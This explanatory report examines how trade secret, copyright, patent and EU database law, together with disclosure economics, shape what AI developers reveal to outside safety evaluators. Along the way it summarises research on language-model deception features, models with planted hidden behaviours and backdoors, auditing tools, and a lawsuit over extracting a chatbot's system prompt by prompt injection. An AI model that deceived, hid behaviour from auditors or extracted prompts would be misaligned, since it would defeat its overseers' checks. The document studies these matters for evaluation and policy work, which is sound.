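# How intellectual property law affects what AI developers disclose to outside safety researchers

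## What do outside safety researchers need from an AI developer?

Intellectual property law lets people and companies control the use of what they have invented, written or kept confidential. AI companies use it, alongside computer security, to protect their trained models, and the developers of the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the inner parts of those models secret. Outside academics, independent evaluation groups and government institutes try to find out whether the models are safe. Much of what they need to see is what the developers want to hide from rivals. These researchers need different things, and some of those needs conflict with the developers' secrecy more than others.

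A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs improve, and anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

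Developers of closed models sell use of the model but keep its weights private. Customers send text through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer's machines run the model and send text back. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

Outside researchers do a few overlapping kinds of safety work on these models. Evaluations systematically test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help a novice build a biological weapon. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its safeguards. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model produced a given output, often by studying the network's internal activity.

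### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers describe levels of access to the model itself with terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted from software testing. Each level includes everything in the one before.

With black-box access, a researcher can send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to test whether a model refuses a request for, say, instructions for making a toxic gas. But one refusal is weak evidence, because outputs are partly random and the same question can get a different answer next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced at least one harmful output for significantly more queries than a single try did. The paper also works out how often unlikely outputs occur at scale. If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million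 chance of producing a harmful output, the model produces one a day on average. A tester who tries one of those queries a hundred times has about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of seeing a harmful output.

Grey-box access also gives researchers some information from inside the model, or some ability to alter it. The most common information is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When a model refuses to answer, researchers can use these probabilities to see how likely the withheld answer was. The most common way to alter the model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples the researcher chooses.

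*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to estimate the risk from the worst query in a much larger deployment. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each query they calculated *p*, the probability that the model under test would give a particular harmful reply. This takes one pass through the network, whereas a tester who could only sample replies would need about a million attempts to see a one-in-a-million reply once. They then converted each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest queries, the highest expected score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers could fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger deployment.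 When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the small test, but it lets testers get information about risk from refusals that black-box testing would record only as passes.

Eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic, and they ran the misuse tests on Anthropic's own models. An outsider would have struggled to run the same tests. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say they know of no closed model since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) that lets users look up the probability of a token they choose.

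White-box access lets a researcher see and change a model's weights and internal activity, which makes it possible to study causes, such as which internal features drive a deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given a secret key. Its answer counted as honest if it revealed the key and deceptive if it did not. The researchers changed individual features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, by adding or subtracting five times the feature's original strength. They labeled a feature a deception feature if this flipped the answer from honest to deceptive or back, and they found 112. Withholding a key is a crude stand-in for deception, since a model may have good reasons to keep a secret, but changing features tests cause and effect, which reading transcripts cannot do.

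The same output can have different causes. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open-weight models on guessing games and simulated stock trading, and found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism an observer would naturally infer.

Deeper access does not always give better answers. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on models in which the experimenters had planted hidden behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion. An AI agent tried to identify the behaviour, using a different tool each time. The best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers a likely reason for the success of black-box auditing. In models with planted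 biases, black-box success closely tracked how often the model openly used the bias in its visible reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Black-box auditing therefore works when the model's visible reasoning shows what it is doing. Models whose reasoning doesn't show this are harder to audit, and are probably the ones that safety researchers worry about most. White-box tools are still immature, which is a reason to want more people working on them.

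Definitions of grey-box and white-box access differ. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and counts fine-tuning as white-box only when it is towards a mathematical objective that the researcher has designed. This report uses the second definition. Under either one, deeper access carries more commercial risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that activations and gradients (the signals that show how to adjust each weight) could help an evaluator recover some of the parameters. Much of the data that a safety researcher wants would therefore also be useful to someone trying to copy the model.

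### Information and time

An evaluator with generous access to a model still needs to see its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words). If the model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or the system prompt may forbid the answer. Without the system prompt, the evaluator cannot tell which explanation is right, and the two call for different conclusions about risk.

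Charnock and colleagues accordingly treat information as a need separate from model access, and time as another. They divide information into four kinds, and each can be thin or rich:

- Training data. A developer might list the topics and sources it excluded, or give a full breakdown of the dataset and let evaluators search it under supervision.
- Deployment settings. These start with the system prompt and the tools the model may use, and run up to the design of the software that lets it act as an agent.
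- Internal test results. At the thin end is a bare assurance: OpenAI once attested to METR, an evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the rich end are complete reports and transcripts.
- Safeguards. A developer can name the protections it uses, or it can hand over filter thresholds and let evaluators test the filters directly.

Casper and colleagues call all of this "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rightly treats it separately from black-, grey- and white-box access, where each level includes the one before it, because a researcher could have a model's weights and still know nothing about the data used to train it.

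The time evaluators get varies just as much. In the most restrictive cases that Charnock and colleagues report, evaluators get no access before release and must test the public product, where filters may hide what the model can do and query limits may leave too little data for statistically sound results. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues would want more for white-box work. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests, build their own tools or rerun tests that failed. However, longer evaluations tie up the developer's staff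 and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators have effectively tested a different one.

A developer that provides too little of one of these can make up for it only a little by providing more of another. Token probabilities can save an evaluator days by reducing the number of samples needed. But a large set of documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read it. And some defects, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

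### How far open-weight models can stand in

Researchers who want white-box access can download an open-weight model instead of asking a developer for access. Much of the white-box literature rests on such models, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues went through the common purposes of research one by one, considering what a researcher can properly conclude from open-weight and closed models.

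| Purpose of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a behaviour is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate the model from the product around it | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the developer supplies details such as probabilities | Yes |
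| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

The conditions in the middle column correspond to three problems. The first is versioning. Developers update and retire closed models, sometimes without notice, so a result may describe a system that no longer exists. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison. The second is credit assignment. A chatbot combines a model with hidden prompts, filters, web search and perhaps a calculator, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced the behaviour. The third is restricted access to information, such as the probabilities a model computes. A doctor can ask a model how confident it is in a diagnosis, but the number in its answer may not match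 the probability it computed.

The table implies that red-teaming a closed model gives stronger evidence of danger than of safety. A red-teamer who gets the model to do something dangerous has shown that it can happen, and that finding holds whichever version was tested. Failed attempts show much less, but they are the results a developer would like to cite as evidence of safety.

"Sometimes", in the last row, refers to cases where researchers need more than the weights. Tracing a behaviour to its origin in training can require the training data, the gradients, or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers also need the training data to rule out that it contained the test questions. A few model families, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with data, code and checkpoints, but most open-weight models do not.

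Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten for earlier models, based on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

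A model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for much research. Someone studying how language models in general represent a lie can learn a great deal from a model that is half a year old. But when capabilities advance suddenly, even a few months' lag can leave a large gap. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability since its testing began. A dangerous ability may first appear in a model that outsiders cannot inspect, and findings about one company's model do not automatically apply to another's. Michaelov and colleagues stress that even a new version of the same model can differ abruptly from the old one, in both its internals and its behavior. Determining whether a particular closed model is fit for release therefore requires examining that model.

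Cost further limits researchers' use of open models as a substitute. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware in early 2025 took at least $200,000 worth of chips, or $300,000 at full precision, before the cost of servers. Few university groups could buy that hardware outright, but researchers can rent machines, and publicly funded services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States give them free access to the internals of widely used open models.

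### Telling everyone and telling a few

A developer may disclose something to one group and withhold it from another, so it isn't enough to ask whether it was disclosed. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks every access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model, in what manner, and to which group. The group matters most for the law.

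Public disclosure means releasing information or a model to everyone. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Any academic or competitor can now study them at any depth. The release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but as Bengio and colleagues note, it cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

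Controlled sharing means giving information or access to chosen people who have agreed to keep it confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI, but not rival developers, several versions of their safety filters to attack, along with details of how the safeguards work, their known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assign. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of what deeper access makes possible, since the institutes could target weak points they would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

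A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer can share a trade secret with government testers under a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal protection, but loses that protection by making the information available for public download. Controlled sharing also carries some risk, because evaluators who work for several developers may inadvertently take know-how from one to the next.

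## What law protects model weights, and how strongly?

American law gives developers strong rights against theft of secret weights, but very few against copying once the weights are published. Congress has passed no intellectual property statute specifically for AI, so courts apply general rules written with books, machines and business secrets in mind. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide with an American chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, lists copyright as the protection for code, patents for some methods, and trade secrecy for weights, datasets and prompts. Contracts cover much of what remains.

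### Trade secrets

A developer can sue over a stolen trade secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 or under state law. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, while New York relies on case law. The federal and state tests are similar. The developer must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has independent economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out. It must also show misappropriation, which means that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft, or disclosed or used it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had obtained it wrongly.

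Secret weights easily pass the first part of this test. Sarah Tishler, a litigator at the law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models comfortably meet the definition. The developer does not have to register or publish anything, and protection lasts as long as the weights stay secret. Weights can qualify even though a training run produced them. Camilla Hrdy points out in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025) that trade secret law, unlike copyright and patent law, does not require a human creator.

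The same law can cover much of the other information evaluators want. Chambers lists algorithms, architectures, training data and deployment know-how as candidates for protection, along with "negative know-how", or knowledge of what did not work. A developer's internal record of failed safeguards could probably qualify.

Trade secret law allows rivals to discover the same information independently or to reverse engineer it, which means working out how a product was made by studying the product. A company that trains an equally good model through its own work owes the first developer nothing, even if their methods are identical.

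### Why developers bind researchers by contract

What counts as a reasonable measure depends on the circumstances. For AI companies, Chambers recommends technical controls (tiered access, encryption, monitoring for attempts to extract the model), internal rules for staff, and contracts. Contracts and technical controls carry particular weight in court. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that recent decisions of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, suggest judges will keep asking whether the owner imposed tangible contractual and technical limits on use and disclosure.

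If a developer lets a university laboratory study a model's internal activity without signing a confidentiality agreement, the laboratory may have no duty to keep what it learns secret. If the developer later sues a rival over a theft unrelated to the laboratory, the rival can also cite the laboratory's access to argue that the developer never treated the information as secret. A signed agreement removes most of that risk and makes the same disclosure evidence that the developer took care to protect the information. Developers therefore have a reason to require confidentiality agreements from all outside researchers, even those they trust completely.

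Standard terms of use may not be enough to create a duty of confidentiality. The terms of OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, stated that its software contained confidential information. Hrdy, in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that they bound users to keep it confidential, because they were mass-market terms that nobody negotiated. An evaluator who signs an agreement about particular information is more likely to have such a duty than someone who clicks "I agree" to use a chatbot. A cautious developer will therefore want a signed agreement before giving grey-box or white-box access, which takes lawyers and time on both sides.

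The requirement also affects researchers who only have black-box access. Companies may respond to probing questions by strengthening their models' defences against them. Chambers observes in the trade secrets guide that this makes the hidden information harder to get and more likely to deserve legal protection. But a safety researcher checking whether a model leaks its instructions sends much the same questions as a competitor trying to copy them, so defences that stop the competitor will often stop the researcher too.

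Trade secret law requires reasonable measures to protect secrecy, not perfect ones, so a developer does not have to refuse researchers confidential access to keep its rights. It may have other good reasons to refuse, such as the risk of a leak.

### Can someone lawfully reverse engineer a model?

In 2023 Hrdy, a law professor now at Rutgers, asked a panel at a trade secret conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. Since then, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and model extraction (recovering a model's parameters or abilities by querying it) have made at least partial reverse engineering realistic. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In 2026 Elon Musk admitted in court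 that his American company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

Distillation produces different weights that yield similar behaviour, without requiring access to the originals, and the DTSA expressly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. However, developers' terms of use commonly forbid it, and some older software cases suggest that breaking such terms may be misappropriation as well as breach of contract. The difference matters because a trade secret claim carries harsher remedies than a contract claim and can reach third parties who never agreed to the terms.

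Hrdy argues that, under federal law, reverse engineering a publicly distributed model is not trade secret theft, even if the developer's terms forbid it. As Rutgers Law summarises the argument, the DTSA makes reverse engineering lawful, and the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state therefore cannot treat reverse engineering as misappropriation because a company's terms include a standard clause forbidding it. On this view, the developer could still sue its own customer for breach of contract.

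This argument faces at least two difficulties. First, the DTSA also has a clause that preserves other remedies for misappropriation, including those under state law, and a court might read it as letting states set stricter rules. Second, a closed model may not count as "distributed", because its customers receive only answers, whereas someone who buys a program receives a copy and can take it apart. Tishler describes a theory on which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner has deliberately kept on its own machines. On that theory, distillation would look more like extracting something the owner never offered for sale than like taking apart a purchased product.

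Developers can also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public and not itself a trade secret. The court still held that taking so many by machine could be improper, and compared it to photographing a secret from the air. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

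The comparison has limits. Compulife's secret was a database, and the quotes came from that database, so anyone who collected enough quotes had a copy of a large part of it. A model's answers, even 16 million of them, would show what the model does without revealing its weights. *Compulife* therefore fits an attack that recovers actual parameters better than it fits ordinary distillation. It also does not bind the federal courts in California, where several leading developers are based. As Tishler writes, no published decision directly addresses the question.

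In older software cases, courts have let companies keep trade secret rights in their source code after selling the compiled program to the public, because compiled code is hard to turn back into source code. By the same reasoning, selling access to a model should not forfeit the secrets inside it. But this reasoning depends on extraction being difficult. If it becomes easy enough for any competent user, a court could decide that the information is readily ascertainable and is no longer a trade secret, or never was one.

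The uncertainty extends to people who use open-weight models. Tishler imagines a startup that builds on a downloaded model and later learns that its makers had distilled it from a closed model, violating the closed model developer's terms. The startup's liability would depend on whether it knew or had reason to know about the distillation. Academic researchers who download such models are in a similar position, although the developer would first have to persuade a court that the distillation was misappropriation.

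### *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*

The first lawsuit to test some of these questions concerned a system prompt. In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had extracted the system prompt of OpenEvidence's chatbot for doctors through prompt injection, which uses inputs written to make a model disregard its instructions. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels". Its claims included breach of its terms of use, unauthorised access to a computer and circumvention of access controls.

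Hrdy expected that the trade secret claim would at first look very strong to the court. Members of the public could ask OpenEvidence's chatbot only two questions a week, while licensed medical professionals had unlimited use. The complaint alleged that Pathway had gained unlimited use with another person's medical identification number, in breach of the terms.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) disputes OpenEvidence's account. It describes a single 15-minute chat by Pathway's chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor who had no American identification number and had registered under his real name. According to the memorandum, the chatbot answered with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." Pathway added that OpenEvidence's complaint described only attempts to obtain the prompt, and that OpenEvidence's own head of engineering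 had opened a Pathway account while posing as a doctor. If this account is accurate, the case was a poor test of the law on reverse engineering, because someone who tries and fails to learn a secret has not acquired it.

A ruling could still have been useful. Hrdy listed what the court would have had to decide, starting with whether the prompt was a trade secret. A system prompt may be readily ascertainable if a few clever questions can reveal it. It may also have little value as a secret; Pathway noted that Anthropic publishes some of its own. And a company that opens its chatbot to the public may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret. The court would then have had to decide whether prompt injection is more like taking apart a product bought in a shop or breaking into a computer, and how much weight to give the terms of use.

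The court never answered these questions in the Pathway case. Doximity, another medical technology company that OpenEvidence was suing, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit without prejudice, which left it free to raise the claims again. It planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The two companies settled a year later, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

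### *xAI v. OpenAI*

A second dispute shows how much a developer must prove when a departing employee takes its secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to get confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On June 15 she dismissed it for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she thought continuing would be "futile".

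By then the case had narrowed to xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, had disclosed training techniques for its Grok 4 model in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. Judge Lin found two faults with this theory, which Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

One fault was that xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential" to show what OpenAI's engineers knew. It had to show that they took the word to mean confidential to xAI, and that they realised the material was a trade secret. But innocent explanations were just as plausible. For example, the word might have referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment talks private.

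The other fault was that, even if Li had revealed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. The judge held that a company does not legally acquire a secret by passively hearing it, or encourage theft by asking a new hire to talk about past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

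This was one trial judge's ruling on what xAI had alleged, and a plaintiff with stronger evidence may do better. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI with far more specific allegations. Apple claims that a former employee downloaded dozens of its confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive told job candidates to bring "actual parts" of Apple products to interviews. No court has yet decided whether any of these claims are true.

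The xAI ruling also bears on outside evaluation, though the case did not involve evaluators. Suppose an evaluator with several clients accidentally reveals developer A's secret to staff at developer B. Developer A might have no claim against developer B unless developer B knowingly used the secret. Tishler argues in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that use would be very hard to prove. That would leave developer A with a claim against the evaluator, which is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss. Developers who think this way will choose their evaluators carefully and show them as little as the work allows.

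Companies still bring trade secret claims despite these weaknesses. Tishler cites a count of 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, up roughly 20% from the previous year and the most since the DTSA took effect. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say such suits are popular among AI companies partly because competition for engineers is fierce and partly because other intellectual property protection is scarce.

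### Copyright

Copyright continues after a work is published, so a novelist can sell copies of a book and still sue anyone who prints more without permission. If copyright protected model weights in the same way, a developer could publish them for any researcher to examine and still forbid rivals to copy them into a product.

Copyright probably does not protect model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable, chiefly because a court could treat them as purely functional. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, and US law expressly excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, traces this exclusion to *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping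 system gave its owner no exclusive right to the system. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs.

American copyright also requires a human author, which weights lack because an automated process sets their values, although people write the training code. As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no American court had squarely held that copyright protects model weights.

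The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them to ordinary software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, and copyright protects it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post, adds that the people who direct a training run might count as authors because they keep high-level control of it. They choose the data, the architecture and the goals of training, much as a photographer arranges a scene and lets the camera record it.

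But a compiled program is a translation of source code that a person wrote, and model weights have no such source text. The photographer also has a fair idea of how the picture will look, whereas engineers cannot predict individual weights and often cannot interpret them afterwards. Even if a court accepted the argument about authorship, the objection about function would remain, which the blog post treats as harder to overcome. Each weight is a functional number, and no one can express it differently without changing what it does.

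Developers hold copyright in the code that runs a model, provided people wrote it. This gives them little control over the model, because anyone who has the weights can write new code that implements the same architecture and runs them. This limit matters most for open-weight developers. Henderson and Lemley question whether an open-weight licence has anything to license if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

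### Patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application, in return for publishing an explanation of it. The explanation must be full enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention without undue experimentation. Unlike trade secret protection, the right holds even against people who later make the same invention on their own.

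Patents are a poor fit for model weights. Chambers considers weights unlikely to qualify, because bare numbers fall outside the categories of things that US patent law covers. A patent on one set of numbers would also be easy to avoid, since a little further training changes the numbers but leaves the model's behaviour much the same. And if a developer had to publish its weights to get the patent, it would be giving every rival the model when it was most valuable, in return for a right that would far outlast the model's usefulness.

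Training methods are more likely to qualify for a patent, provided the application claims a specific technical improvement. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, refused protection for generic machine learning applied to a new field. The patent office has since become more open to AI patents, and in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) it rejected treating AI claims as ineligible as a category.

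Patent law can require fairly little disclosure. The patent office's appeal board upheld claims in one case where the application named the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and how it was trained. The board turned down another application that explained neither the algorithm nor how it generated its scores. Applicants do not have to provide their training data.

Even a modest disclosure could help safety researchers, who often lack basic facts about how a closed model was made. But a developer has reason to hesitate before patenting a training method, because the published patent tells rivals how to use the method, and the owner cannot easily see whether they are using it inside their own data centres. Chambers reports that developers commonly patent selected technical improvements and keep weights, training data and know-how secret. Developers therefore choose what to publish,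 and it may have little to do with safety.

### The EU database right

The European Union also has a database right, which the United States lacks. A 1996 directive gives it to those who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, they can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents, and a substantial new investment can start a new term. The right does not depend on secrecy, so if it covered weights, a developer could publish them and still have some control over copying.

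The Wolters Kluwer post argues that EU database protection could cover model weights, but two lines of case law from the EU's Court of Justice make this difficult. One requires a database to consist of independent items, which people can separate without destroying their value as information. A weight taken out of its network is just a number. In reply, the post cites *Verlag Esterbauer*, in which the court accepted that a topographical map could be a database and asked whether the extracted material had value for anyone interested in it. The comparison is a stretch, because a point taken from a map, unlike an isolated weight, still shows a cyclist where a path runs.

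The other obstacle is harder to overcome. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, the court held that investment in finding and collecting existing material counts, but investment in creating it does not. Training a model looks like creation. The post suggests that weights represent information already present in the training data, so that training merely organises it. But one could say the same of almost anything made from data, and a court that agreed would leave little of the distinction between collecting material and creating it.

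In any case, only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right, so it might help Mistral, a French developer, but would do little for the American companies with the strongest models. If a court did extend the right to weights, an outside researcher who fine-tuned a European open-weight model and shared the result would probably be reusing a substantial part of the original. The researcher would then need the developer's permission, most likely through the licence.

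The table compares the four regimes as they apply to models.

| Regime | What it covers | What the holder must do | What it leaves free | Does it reward secrecy or publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret law | Secret weights, data, prompts, methods and know-how | Take reasonable measures to keep them secret | Independent discovery and reverse engineering, though how far the latter extends to models is unsettled | Secrecy, but it permits controlled sharing |
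| US copyright | Code written by people; probably not weights | Create an original work, and generally register a US work before suing | Ideas, functions and independent creation | Neither; protection survives publication |
| US patents | Specific technical methods; probably not weights | Apply, and explain how the invention works | Anything outside the patent's claims, and everything once it expires | Publication of methods |
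| EU database right | Doubtful for weights, and only for holders based in the EU | Invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents | Independent creation and the use of insubstantial parts | Neither; protection survives publication |

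## Why do firms keep secrets when they could disclose?

Trade secret law lets a developer share its secrets under a confidentiality agreement but does not require it to share anything. What a firm reveals depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose. Economists have studied that choice since the 1960s, mostly in manufacturing.

### Arrow's paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that competitive markets probably produce too little research, partly because information is hard to sell. It can cost a lot to discover and almost nothing to copy. Any buyer can pass it on, so a single sale may end the seller's monopoly.

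A buyer deciding whether to pay for a secret manufacturing method needs to know how good it is, but "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". Once the seller has explained the method, the buyer has it and no longer needs to pay. A seller who cannot solve this problem will keep the method for its own factory, even if other firms could make better use of it.

Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow noted that this paradox disappears if the seller keeps legal rights over how others use the information. A patent gives such rights, and a confidentiality agreement gives weaker ones. Without such rights, buyers have to guess what the information is worth, for example from what similar information was worth to them in the past.

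A safety researcher who asks for white-box access is in a similar position. The developer wants to know what the access would achieve before it takes the risk. The researcher may suspect that a model's internal activity would reveal whether it can tell when it is being tested, but cannot say before looking whether this will work or how much the answer would be worth. After looking, the researcher has also seen whatever the developer was afraid of revealing. A confidentiality agreement limits what the researcher may do with that knowledge, but neither side can know in advance what the research will find. The developer will probably rely on past experience, as Arrow's buyers do, and this favours established evaluators and familiar methods.

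In practice, firms do sell secrets. Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?*, found that young technology companies whose income came mainly from licensing rated secrecy as more important than did companies that mainly sold products or services. If Arrow's paradox always held, the licensing companies should have relied on patents instead, yet they rated secrecy and patents about equally. One explanation is that companies license their less valuable information as secrets and patent the rest. Another, which Levine and Sichelman take from the legal scholar Michael Burstein, is that sellers reveal information in layers, starting with enough to interest the buyer. Researchers could negotiate access in layers too, for example by starting with token probabilities and asking for more once those had produced something useful.

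### Who profits from an innovation

Arrow's argument does not explain why some firms prosper and others fail after outsiders learn their ideas. The business economist David Teece took up that question in a 1986 paper, which he later revised. The revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, uses the example of EMI, a British music and electronics company. EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield led the work behind the CAT scanner, which Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Within six years the company had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

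Teece starts with appropriability, the extent to which a firm can stop imitators from taking the profits of its innovation. This depends on the law and on the kind of knowledge involved. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can pass on only by demonstrating it, so it is hard to steal. Codified knowledge is easier to send and take. Teece cites the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as a well-protected technology. The simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, is his example of a badly protected one, since anyone who has read about it can use it. Model weights are an extreme case of codified knowledge, but much of the skill needed to train the next model is tacit and stays with the staff.

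Where protection is weak, profits tend to go to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Some of these assets are generic. Most of the equipment for making running shoes can make many kinds of shoe, so an innovator can hire a manufacturer. Other assets are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair facilities, which were of little use without the engine. An innovator that lacks specialised assets may lose most of the profit to a rival that has them.

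Secrecy therefore matters less to a firm with strong complementary assets, because rivals can do less with what they learn. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, applied this reasoning to deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks. Much deep learning software was already open source, so a company that wanted to profit from deep learning needed large amounts of good training data and a distinct product. Teece was writing about software tools, which a company can give away while keeping its trained models secret.

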